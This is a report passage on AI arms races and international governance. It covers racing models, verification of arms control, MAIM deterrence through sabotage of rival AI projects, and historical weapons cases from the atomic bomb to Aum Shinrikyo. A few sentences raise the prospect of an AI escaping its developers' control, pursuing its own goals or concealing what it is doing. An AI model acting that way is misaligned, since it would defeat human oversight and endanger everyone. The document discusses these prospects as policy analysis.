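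If everyone knows everything, only the gap between the top two teams matters. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by the size of that gap. The leader therefore cuts its safety just far enough that overtaking isn't worth the risk to the second team. This happens when the leader's safety level equals the gap divided by *e*, the enmity between the teams. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.25, the leader's safety level is 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%.

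Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for a few values:

| Teams | *μ* | *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and so does making skill matter more. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, a weak and reckless team is unlikely to beat many competitors.

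Surprisingly, ignorance about capabilities is always safest in this model. Knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low, as in the second row, but it is less safe in the third. When a state shows what its AI can do in a war, rivals learn roughly where they stand. If they find that the race is close, the model predicts that everyone will take more risks.

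This isn't a good argument for secrecy in general. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Their model also deals only with information about capability, since it assumes all the teams already know exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners. It doesn't cover an attack that teaches officials they had underestimated the danger, and such an attack might well make them more careful.

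The paper also acknowledges several simplifications. All teams are equally hostile to one another, they have either perfect knowledge or none, and the model finds the equilibrium without following the race over time. More important for governments, the model has only one race with one winner, and no team can leave the race, inspect a rival's precautions or force a rival to stop. Given these simplifications, the directions of the effects are probably more useful than the percentages.

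### What makes arms control feasible

States sometimes agree to limit weapons. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that success depends on how desirable and how feasible control is. Control is most desirable when a weapon horrifies people but has little military value, so a clear use of AI in war could hurt the prospects for control by showing that AI is militarily valuable. Feasibility depends on the social and political factors that help or hinder an agreement.

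Scharre and Lamberth doubted that a ban on all military uses of AI could work, because AI is widely available and has many civilian uses. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) adds that no outside authority can enforce such agreements, so states generally rely on reciprocity. This is harder to maintain when many actors have the technology and one defection tempts others to follow. In a later article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lamberth and Scharre were somewhat more hopeful and suggested steps that states could take immediately to improve the chances of later agreements.

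Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argued that fear of cheating alone can't explain why states fail to reach arms control deals, because a state could open its territory to its rival's inspectors. But the rival might also learn other things, such as where to aim in a war. A workable deal therefore has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. If no level of access does both, there will be no deal, even if both states would prefer one.

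In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, a state considering cheating weighs the expected gain from a secret programme (the chance of success times the value of success, minus the programme's cost) against the reward for compliance, which it loses if its rival catches it. Better monitoring makes that loss more likely. Sometimes ordinary spying is good enough that the states don't need inspectors. Coe and Vaynman think this is why the naval treaties between the world wars could limit battleships, which are hard to build in secret.

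Broader limits failed in the same period. Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it couldn't otherwise be sure about Germany. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The obstruction left other governments unconvinced that it had none and contributed to the 2003 war.

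Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, classified 24 technologies by two properties to find which make this problem worst. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, whereas Jervis's distinction was between attack and defence. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy.

A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, so spies can count battleships from a distance. Nuclear plants are harder to judge from outside, but they are isolated enough that inspectors can visit them without learning much about a country's other forces. Arms control is hardest when a technology looks the same in military and civilian use and is widespread. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone", and found that agreements had failed for almost every technology in it, including drones and cyber weapons.

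They expect AI to fall into the same category. Evidence of an AI system's military purpose would probably be in its code, and a state that let inspectors read the code might reveal the workings of many of its other systems. They suggest that states limit how they use AI instead of what they possess, for instance by agreeing not to use it against certain targets. Compliance is then easier to observe, but other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. Such an agreement could let them punish a harmful use without having prevented the build-up that made it possible.

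Large training runs may be a partial exception. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor any run above a certain amount of computation. Such a run needs thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of power and cooling, all of which leave physical evidence. But the same chips may also serve companies, spies and the army. A monitor checking the size of one run could learn how quickly the country can mobilize its computing power.

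Daley thinks AI makes the trade-off harder to manage. Better analysis can catch more cheating, but it can also extract more secrets from the same records. The inspected state then releases less, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access. He proposes "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can check that monitors collect and keep only what they need to judge compliance. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government. As training methods improve, a training run below the limit might also eventually produce a model that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

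None of this helps unless both sides want a deal, as Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out. In Daley's case, a leader that expected its advantage to last would have little reason to warn its rival. But *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) says that states are reluctant to accept burdensome checks on AI partly because it is a low priority for them, and that this could change as the risks become more pressing. A frightening attack might therefore lead governments to accept inspections that they now refuse, though it wouldn't make AI easier to inspect.

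### Deterrence by sabotage

States that can't agree on limits might still deter each other from racing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls its version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper is by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang.

The argument starts with a state that tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its rivals have reason to fear that it will lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and become overwhelmingly powerful. Either way, they have an incentive to sabotage the project, by secretly degrading a training run or, at the extreme, by attacking data centres. If every state expects this, none should make the attempt. In the worked example, the threat of sabotage lowers *a*,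 because a state that races alone no longer expects to win.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' position, and they recommend that states use espionage and sabotage to detect and deter destabilizing projects. To make the arrangement more stable, they want states to tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow some transparency into those centres. The rest of their strategy is to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists and to use AI to strengthen the state's own economy and armed forces. So they hope to deter a bid for total dominance while much military competition continues below that level.

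Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are sympathetic critics. They count deterrence among the promising alternatives to racing, because it makes each side slow the other down instead of speeding itself up. But they have three objections:

- Threats of sabotage could escalate into military conflict.
- Sabotage would probably delay AI rather than stop it permanently.
- If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other covert sabotage, only missile strikes would be left as a threat, which would be dangerously unstable.

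The stability measures in *Superintelligence Strategy* partly address the first objection. A state that has explained its intermediate steps has options short of a missile strike, and a strike would kill fewer people if data centres were remote. As for the second objection, a delay could still be valuable if governments used it to negotiate or to make AI safer.

The third objection is harder to answer, because Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to guard their models against theft, and some of those protections would also keep saboteurs out. A defender of MAIM could reply that data centres depend on power lines and cooling equipment, which are harder to protect than software. But attacking that equipment is also closer to an act of war.

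Timing is a further problem, because a nuclear attack is obvious, whereas a saboteur has to find a dangerous AI project before it succeeds. A state that waits for a clear use of the finished system could act too late. More transparency would help, but it would also help a rival choose targets. Coe and Vaynman mention that inspectors might gather targeting information for limited strikes. States that fear this will be reluctant to offer the transparency that MAIM needs.

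Under MAIM, intelligence agencies would watch foreign laboratories, prepare cyberattacks and protect their own country's developers. An agency that took AI's dangers very seriously could do all of this and look the same from abroad as one trying to win an arms race.

### Is "arms race" the right name?

Paul Scharre argues that competition over AI looks more like an ordinary security dilemma than an arms race. As *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarizes his case, AI is a general-purpose technology that spreads widely, unlike a weapon that rivals can count, and military spending on it has grown far more slowly than spending in real arms races. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) takes a similar view and adds that uncertainty about how others will use AI makes the dilemma worse.

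The researcher Katja Grace objected to the label "arms race" for another reason in *Time* in 2023. She argued that one side can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself, so even the leader could lose by hurrying.

Scharre's point about spending is weaker than it looks, because companies pay for most frontier AI and a government can use their models for military purposes without having paid to develop them. Military budgets may therefore leave out much of the build-up. His broader point still seems right, because American AI companies have plenty of commercial reasons to compete with one another and would presumably keep building if China stopped.

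Calling AI rivalry between states an arms race can make one more likely. In the stag hunt version of the game, each state holds back only if it is confident that the other will, and officials who keep describing an arms race give both sides a reason to expect the worst. But dropping the term wouldn't remove the problem, because commercial competition can still produce models that frighten a foreign government.

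Even an arms race doesn't reliably lead to war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* says the connection depends on the underlying rivalry, on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states are responding to each other or merely modernizing at the same time. It also suggests that much of today's investment in autonomous systems may have little to do with any particular demonstration in a smaller war. If military AI budgets rise after a successful operation, they might have risen anyway, so comparing them with officials' earlier plans gives better evidence of what the operation changed.

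## Weapons whose military use became clear as historical cases

Only a few people worried about military aircraft, poison gas, biological weapons and the atomic bomb when these were still just possibilities. Governments later built all four and used them in war, so their histories show what officials did before and after the danger became clear.

In the table, "first warning" means the earliest known time someone raised the danger with a government or governments discussed it together. "Domestic control" means a law or order that limited the technology at home. Some dates are approximate because armies experimented with these weapons before spending much on them.

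| Weapon | First warning | First serious spending | First use in war | Domestic control | International limit | First kind of action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic | March 1939, approach to the US Navy | Winter 1941–42, after $6,000 in February 1940 | August 1945 | August 1946, US Atomic Energy Act | 1963, partial test ban; the Baruch Plan failed in 1946 | Build-up |
| Bombing from aircraft | 1899, Hague conference | About 1908–1911 | November 1911, Italians in Libya | 1911, British limits on flying; 1926, US licensing | 1899, five-year ban; 1977, ban on area bombing of cities | Restraint, which lapsed |
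| Poison gas | 1899, Hague conference | Winter 1914–15 | April 1915 for lethal gas on a large scale | 1969, US limits on transport and open-air tests | 1899, ban on gas shells; 1925, ban on use; 1993, ban on possession | Restraint, which collapsed |
| Biological | 1925 at the latest, Geneva conference | 1930s in Japan; 1942 in the United States | 1940, Japanese attacks on Chinese towns; German agents infected livestock in the First World War | November 1969, US renunciation | 1925, ban on use; 1972, ban on possession | Restraint on use |

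Governments tried to limit gas, biological weapons and bombing before they had built up much, but the early limits didn't prevent a build-up. Atomic weapons were the only ones they built up before trying to limit them. After each weapon was first used, the next treaty aimed at it was slow to come, taking 10 years for gas, 18 for atomic weapons, 32 for biological weapons and 66 for bombing.

### Atomic weapons

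The American government first heard about atomic weapons from worried scientists. In March 1939 George Pegram of Columbia University arranged for the physicist Enrico Fermi to meet officials from the Navy Department. The Navy only expressed interest and asked to be kept informed, according to Smyth's official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*.

That August, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that he had drafted with the refugee physicist Leo Szilard. It warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany seemed to be working on the problem. Roosevelt's adviser Alexander Sachs could not present it until 11 October. The Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)* recounts that Roosevelt worried about finding the money, then changed his mind over breakfast the next day. He did not think the United States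 could risk letting Hitler be the only one with such a weapon.

Roosevelt's decision led to a committee and, in February 1940, to $6,000 for research materials. Gosling (2010) notes in *The Manhattan Project* that private foundations paid for most of the work in 1939 and 1940. This caution was reasonable at the time, though it looks complacent now. Fermi thought in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". Nobody had shown that uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb would need, could sustain an explosive chain reaction, or had a practical way to separate it in quantity.

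In the summer of 1941, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, was still not convinced that uranium research would be useful in a war. He had asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess it. In its first report, in May, the Academy said that a bomb was possible at some point but certainly not before 1945. In its second, in July, it could promise no immediate applications.

A few days later Bush received a draft report from the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists whom the British government had asked to study the problem. The committee estimated that:

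- ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for an enormous explosion;
- existing aircraft could carry the bomb;
- it could be ready in about two years.

Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October without waiting for a third American review. Roosevelt told him to move quickly, but not to start production without permission. The American reviewers reported in November that a bomb would need 2 to 100 kilograms of uranium, and that separating enough of it would cost $50–100 million. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a month later. Gosling writes that by the spring of 1942 the project was short of time but not of money.

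A serious programme began two years after Einstein's letter and more than three years before anyone used an atomic weapon, so the government didn't need to see clear use before it acted. Bush had heard general warnings for more than a year, but the MAUD report, by scientists he trusted, gave him the bomb's likely weight, a way to deliver it and a date when it could be ready. This fits Dahl's theory that warnings work when they are specific and reach a receptive official, although the report was a technical estimate rather than intelligence about an attack.

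Roosevelt acted because he feared a rival would get the bomb first, and the obvious response was to build one, as Szilard and his colleagues had asked. But their fear of Germany turned out to be greatly exaggerated. German scientists made little progress toward a bomb during the war, and the Allies learned this only in 1944, when the Alsos intelligence mission followed their armies into Europe.

The American project continued after the discovery that Germany had no significant bomb programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos once he learned this, but hardly anyone followed him. By late 1944 the government was no longer racing Germany, but it still wanted the bomb because it was a powerful weapon. By 1945, according to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard had come to fear that the United States would use the bomb, and he drafted a petition for the project's scientists to sign.

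The atomic attack on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 was about as clear as a military use can be. Within a day, President Truman announced that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb. Stalin already had a small atomic programme, and on 20 August, two weeks after the attack, his government set up a special committee with sweeping powers to speed it up.

The United States took almost a year after Hiroshima to enact domestic controls. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave a civilian commission control of the programme and made the government the only legal owner of material that could fuel a bomb. It also made information about atomic weapons secret by default and cut off cooperation even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Scientists had campaigned against an earlier bill that they thought left too much power with the Army.

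The act strictly limited private companies and foreigners, but it did not limit how many bombs the United States could make, and much of it was meant to protect the American lead. A similar law on AI could put frontier models under tight government control without slowing their military development.

### The Baruch Plan and the arms race

The United States tried to put atomic energy under international control. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority with inspectors that would control atomic energy from mining onward. He also proposed an end to weapons development, according to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators.

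The two sides disagreed mainly about who would have to give something up first. Under the plan, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, and only after each stage of international control was in place. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb before serious negotiations about control, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. If the ban had come first, the United States would have given up its bombs without a reliable way to check that nobody else was building them.

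The American and Soviet governments were both willing to condemn atomic weapons. On 14 December 1946 a United Nations committee unanimously adopted a resolution calling for faster work on preventing them. The resolution included most of the wording the Soviet foreign minister had proposed to strengthen the American draft, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But when the commission voted on Baruch's proposals about two weeks later, ten members voted in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. (A newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* dates the vote to 30 December, and official American histories date it to 31 December.) The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

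The Department of Energy's *International Control* notes that the Soviet crash programme and the expansion of the American arsenal both continued during the talks. The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, weeks after Baruch's speech. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the United States responded with a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The American stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 30,000 in the mid-1960s.

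The early nuclear arms race is one of the clearest cases of leaders taking a danger seriously and racing anyway. Hiroshima had shown both the bomb's military value and its danger. In the simple racing game, doubling both the advantage and the risk leaves each state's choice unchanged, and something like that may have happened here. But Stalin probably never seriously considered leaving the United States with a monopoly, so a fairer plan for controlling the bomb might have failed too.

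Lasting limits on nuclear weapons came after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The two countries set up a direct communications link in June 1963. That August, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968, and agreements limiting missile launchers and missile defences in 1972.

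The crisis was only one cause of these limits. Radioactive fallout from an American test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, and the governments had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. Kingdon would say the crisis opened a window for a proposal that was already prepared. The negotiators left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections would be needed to catch cheating. Atmospheric tests were easier to detect from a distance.

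The build-up continued despite these limits. The United States conducted most of its nuclear tests after the 1963 treaty, underground. The Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 3,000 warheads at the time of the Cuban missile crisis to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s, partly because Soviet leaders wanted to avoid backing down again. The agreements made the arms race less dangerous and, from 1972, capped some parts of it. They began nearly two decades after Hiroshima and followed a frightening near miss rather than another use of nuclear weapons.

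### Bombing from the air and poison gas

At the 1899 peace conference in The Hague, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" for five years. There were no working aeroplanes yet. The American delegate William Crozier had argued for a temporary ban because balloons were too inaccurate to be useful, while later aircraft might be precise enough to shorten wars. So the ban was easy to accept partly because governments were giving up little military capability.

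Armies were also slow to adopt the aeroplane. The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903, but the US War Department turned down their offers in 1905 and did not sign a contract until 1908. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs by hand on Ottoman positions in Libya, and European armies soon began buying aircraft in large numbers.

In 1907 governments renewed a lapsed ban on dropping bombs from the air, but Germany, France, Russia and several other military powers stayed out, and the ban applied only if every country in a war had accepted it. German airships bombed Liège in August 1914 and British towns from January 1915.

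After the First World War, officials recognized the danger of bombing and tried to limit it. In 1923 a commission of lawyers drafted rules to protect civilians from bombing, but governments never adopted them. At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932, delegates discussed abolishing bombers altogether. They could not agree on what to do about civil aviation, because a country with many airliners could convert some of them to bombers. Britain also wanted to keep bombing rebellious parts of its empire, which it described as policing outlying regions. By then many people feared bombing, but many also believed that a country needed bombers to deter or answer an attack. Air raids in the Second World War killed hundreds of thousands of civilians.

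The 1899 conference also produced a ban on projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. The American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval officer, refused to accept it. He saw no reason to think gas crueller than other weapons and didn't want to discourage American inventors.

Germany accepted the ban but released chlorine near Ypres on 22 April 1915. Because the gas came from cylinders, German officials could claim they had not broken a rule about projectiles. British and French troops first responded defensively, improvising masks within days, and Britain used gas itself at Loos in September. By the end of the war, gas had caused roughly a million casualties, although it killed a much smaller share of its victims than shells did.

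After that experience, governments signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It did not ban making or storing them, and many states reserved the right to use them in retaliation. The United States signed the protocol, but the Senate did not approve it. The Army's Chemical Warfare Service, which understood gas better than almost anyone else in government, helped organize the opposition, together with chemical companies and veterans' groups. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) again asked the Senate to approve the protocol, which it did in 1974.

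The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War had large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. Italy did use gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, both against opponents who could not retaliate. Germany murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in its camps. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possession and allows inspections, opened for signature in 1993.

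Many of the same governments tried to limit both gas and bombing. Fear of retaliation can't fully explain their restraint with gas, since countries also feared retaliation for bombing cities and did it anyway. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared bombing, gas and submarine warfare in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), and attributed the differences in restraint mainly to the cultures of the armed forces. Many army officers disliked gas, which was awkward to handle and depended on the wind, and they had not built their war plans around it. Britain's air force, by contrast, saw bombing as central to its purpose.

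If Legro is right, restraint after a clear use of AI would depend partly on whether military officers already saw the system as essential to their work. An early ban might then have a better chance than one negotiated after years of adoption. But acting early was not enough for the 1899 conference. Its ban on bombing lapsed before aircraft were of much use, and its rule on gas shells left an obvious gap.

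### Biological weapons

The United States began a biological weapons programme during the Second World War, partly because it feared that Germany and Japan had their own. Japan did have one, and had attacked Chinese towns with plague. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the American programme "had finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort" when President Nixon ended it on 25 November 1969. The government destroyed its stockpile over about the next three years.

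Nixon said that germ weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. This is one of the few cases in which a leader gave up a weapon because it might escape its user's control. But he had other reasons too. The United States had nuclear weapons and did not need germs to deter anyone. Biological weapons were also becoming cheap enough that American research might help much poorer countries make them, as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. The government also faced protests over its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army nerve gas testing site in Utah, which helped draw public attention to chemical and biological weapons.

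The decision itself set out a different rule for each kind of weapon. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) ordered the following:

- **Biological weapons**: the United States would give up all use, limit its programme to defensive research and get rid of its stocks.
- **Lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons**: it would not use them first, but would keep them to deter others and to retaliate.
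- **Riot control agents and herbicides**: the promise not to strike first would not apply to them.

American forces were using the last group in Vietnam at the time. The government therefore gave up the weapons it had least use for and exempted the ones it was using. The early Hague ban on balloons was similarly easy to accept because armies did not depend on the weapon.

The decision still meets a demanding standard for restraint, because the United States destroyed working weapons without requiring anything in return. It also came from inside the national security establishment. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had asked for the review that led to it, though senior military officers wanted to keep some offensive capability. Civilians intervened, as in Posen's theory, but they stopped a programme instead of pushing one forward. They could do this because they believed the United States would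 be at least as safe without the programme.

Nixon also endorsed a British proposal for a treaty, which until then only Canada had supported. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans developing, making and storing biological weapons but has no inspection system. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Baruch had refused to accept such a veto for atomic weapons in 1946.

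The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. From the mid-1970s, Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to develop medicines and vaccines, ran much of the work. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the wider programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. The American memorandum had allowed research into offensive uses if it was needed to design defences, and a suspicious Soviet official could easily have read this exception as a cover story.

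Anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence suspected a leak, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. A senior scientist from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and gave Western agencies much better evidence, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. So the cause of the deaths took about a decade to become clear even to most specialists.

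The response of Western governments was encouraging. They pressed Soviet leaders privately, improved their defences and later paid some former weapons scientists to do other work. The United States did not restart its offensive programme, even after learning that its main rival had been cheating on a huge scale. American officials did not think a germ arsenal would give them much of an advantage. They might react very differently to evidence that China was secretly training a powerful AI model in violation of an agreement.

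### Allen and Chan's comparison

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan drew on several of these cases in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 study from Harvard's Belfer Center. They wrote it for the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Their four cases were nuclear technology, aerospace, biotechnology and cyber.

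Allen and Chan compared the technologies by destructive potential, cost, technical complexity, overlap between civilian and military use, and how hard it is to monitor other countries' work. They thought AI would combine many of the more difficult features of the earlier cases. Their scorecard then looked at how the US government had managed each technology, against three goals:

- preserving American technological leadership;
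- supporting peaceful use;
- reducing the risk of catastrophe.

Separate goals make sense because a government can do well on one and badly on another. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, and its loss helped start an arms race, yet the United States kept a strong position in nuclear technology for decades. Civilian aviation became extremely safe while air forces became much better at destroying cities. When the United States ended its germ weapons programme in 1969, it lowered one kind of risk and kept its lead in biology.

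They drew five lessons:

1. Radical changes in technology lead governments to consider radical policies. Officials who had recently fought a world war were willing to discuss giving an international authority control of atomic energy.
2. Arms races are sometimes unavoidable, but governments can manage them. The 1899 ban on aerial bombing did not prevent air war, while later nuclear agreements did limit some dangers.
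3. Governments have to both promote and restrain commercial activity. Britain sold jet engines to the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and Soviet engineers used copies of them in fighters that flew against British and American pilots in Korea.
4. Governments should set formal goals for safety and pay for the work. Allen and Chan found that safety improved when a government body had both responsibility for it and enough money.
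5. A country's interests change as a technology changes. As germ weapons became cheaper and simpler, the United States gained more from restraint than from continuing to develop them.

The fourth lesson is the most practical, and aviation supports it fairly well. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, Congress created a federal agency responsible for air safety and air traffic control. Flying became much safer over the following decades, but engines, radar and pilot training were also improving, so the agency was not the only cause.

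The design of a regulator also matters. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote the nuclear power industry and regulate its safety, and critics argued that promotion came first. Congress split the two jobs in 1974. A safety office inside a defence ministry that badly wants to deploy AI could face the same conflict.

Allen and Chan recommended that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies set up organizations dedicated to AI safety, and that officials study which uses of AI the United States should seek to restrict by treaty. But their first goal was American leadership, and several of their recommendations were about investing in military AI. They expected agencies to pursue safety work and competition as parts of one policy.

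### How far the comparison can go

There are only four or five cases, and they overlap. The Geneva Protocol and Nixon's review each covered both gas and germ weapons. The same few governments appear throughout, usually while fighting a world war or preparing for another. If the atomic bomb had become feasible in a calmer decade, officials might have been slower to build it and more willing to share control of it, but there is no way to know from one case.

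Choosing cases for their importance also biases the results, because weapons that governments gave up early rarely become important enough to include. The 1899 conference adopted a third ban, on bullets that expand in the body, and armies have mostly kept to it in war. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Adding these cases to the table would make early restraint look more successful. It would also support the idea that restraint works best for weapons armies can do without, since ordinary bullets and other lasers do most of the same jobs.

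The biggest difference between the atomic bomb and AI is probably ownership. The American government paid for the bomb, owned the factories and could keep the results secret, so it could impose domestic control in 1946 without taking much away from existing companies. Private companies now build the leading AI models and sell them to millions of customers, so similar controls on AI would have far more opponents.

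CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from the same think tank as Scharre and Lamberth, compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a particular weapon. No government tried to ban the combustion engine because of the tank. If the comparison is right, different military uses of AI could become clear at many separate times.

The atomic bomb is a poor guide to how officials would recognize the danger from AI. After Hiroshima nobody could argue that ordinary explosives had done the damage, but people will often be able to dispute how much AI contributed to an attack. Sverdlovsk may be a better guide, because it involved a hidden programme and an innocent explanation that took years to disprove. Atomic weapons also require rare materials and large plants. The chips and power needed to train frontier AI models are a partial equivalent,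 but a finished model can be copied.

Biological weapons, like AI, can also spread beyond their user's control. But Nixon was not dealing with a weapon that could pursue its own goals or conceal what it was doing. Past weapons offer little evidence about how agencies would respond to such a danger.

Aviation is probably the closest of these cases to AI overall. Private inventors developed the aeroplane, armies ignored it and then bought it in huge numbers, and the same factories supplied airlines and air forces. Governments eventually regulated aviation strictly. The American law of 1926 introduced licences for civil pilots and safety certificates for civil aircraft, while the Army went on developing bombers under its own rules.

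## Terrorist attacks and computer intrusions as historical cases

Terrorists and hackers mostly use technology that other people developed for ordinary purposes, so their attacks are a closer comparison for the misuse of AI than government programs to build bombs. These cases also show that one clear attack was sometimes not enough to make agencies act.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group whose leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied Armageddon. The police had reasons to investigate it from 1989, when a lawyer who represented members' families disappeared with his wife and baby son. *Aum Alone in Japan* (Kisala, 1995) notes that the police found an Aum badge in the family's home but too little evidence for an arrest. Over the next five years, neighbours, parents, journalists and escaped members complained about the group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Police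 at First Overlooked Obvious Clues* (2001). Its religious status helped shield it, and regional police forces shared little of what they knew.

On 27 June 1994 Aum members sprayed sarin, a nerve agent, from a truck in the city of Matsumoto. Their target was three judges who were about to rule on a lawsuit against the group. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, counts seven dead and more than 500 injured, including all three judges. Investigators identified the sarin within a week, but they suspected a former chemical salesman who lived nearby of releasing it by accident while mixing weedkiller.

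Better clues soon followed. In July, people living near Aum's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji reported a foul smell, but the police left when Aum refused to let them in. Tests then found traces of chemicals used to make sarin. According to an account from the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun ran a front-page story on 1 January 1995 about residue found outside an Aum building. That month an American consultant, Kyle Olson, predicted that the next sarin attack would be in the Tokyo subway.

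The police finally planned a raid in March, over a kidnapping. Aum's leaders found out and decided to disrupt it. On 20 March, five members punctured bags of sarin on trains converging on Tokyo's government district. The attack killed 12 people, by the count at the time, and injured thousands. Chemical weapons experts told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that purer sarin and a better way of spreading it could have killed tens of thousands. Aum had apparently dismantled its spraying truck the previous summer for fear that the police would find it, so even a police visit that got no further than the gate may have saved lives.

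The Matsumoto attack is a difficult case for the prediction that governments will act once use becomes clear. Terrorists had used a nerve agent on civilians, and officials had confirmed what it was, yet governments did very little in the nine months before the Tokyo attack. The missing fact was who had done it. American agencies hadn't noticed Aum, and one senior law enforcement official told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that "they weren't on our radar screen". Governments could respond just as weakly to an AI-enabled attack if investigators established that a model was involved but mistook the attack for an accident.

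Within two days of the Tokyo attack, about 3,000 police raided 25 Aum sites, and by September they had arrested 398 members, some for offences as small as failing to return a library book. Within about a month of the attack, Japan's parliament banned making or possessing sarin. Japan took far longer to decide what to do about the group itself. An independent commission refused to dissolve Aum in January 1997, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Security Examination Commission*. Parliament then passed a law allowing surveillance of groups whose members had attempted indiscriminate mass murder in the past ten years, a condition listed in The Japan Times' *Highlights of the legislation* (1999). The surveillance began in January 2000, nearly five years after the attack.

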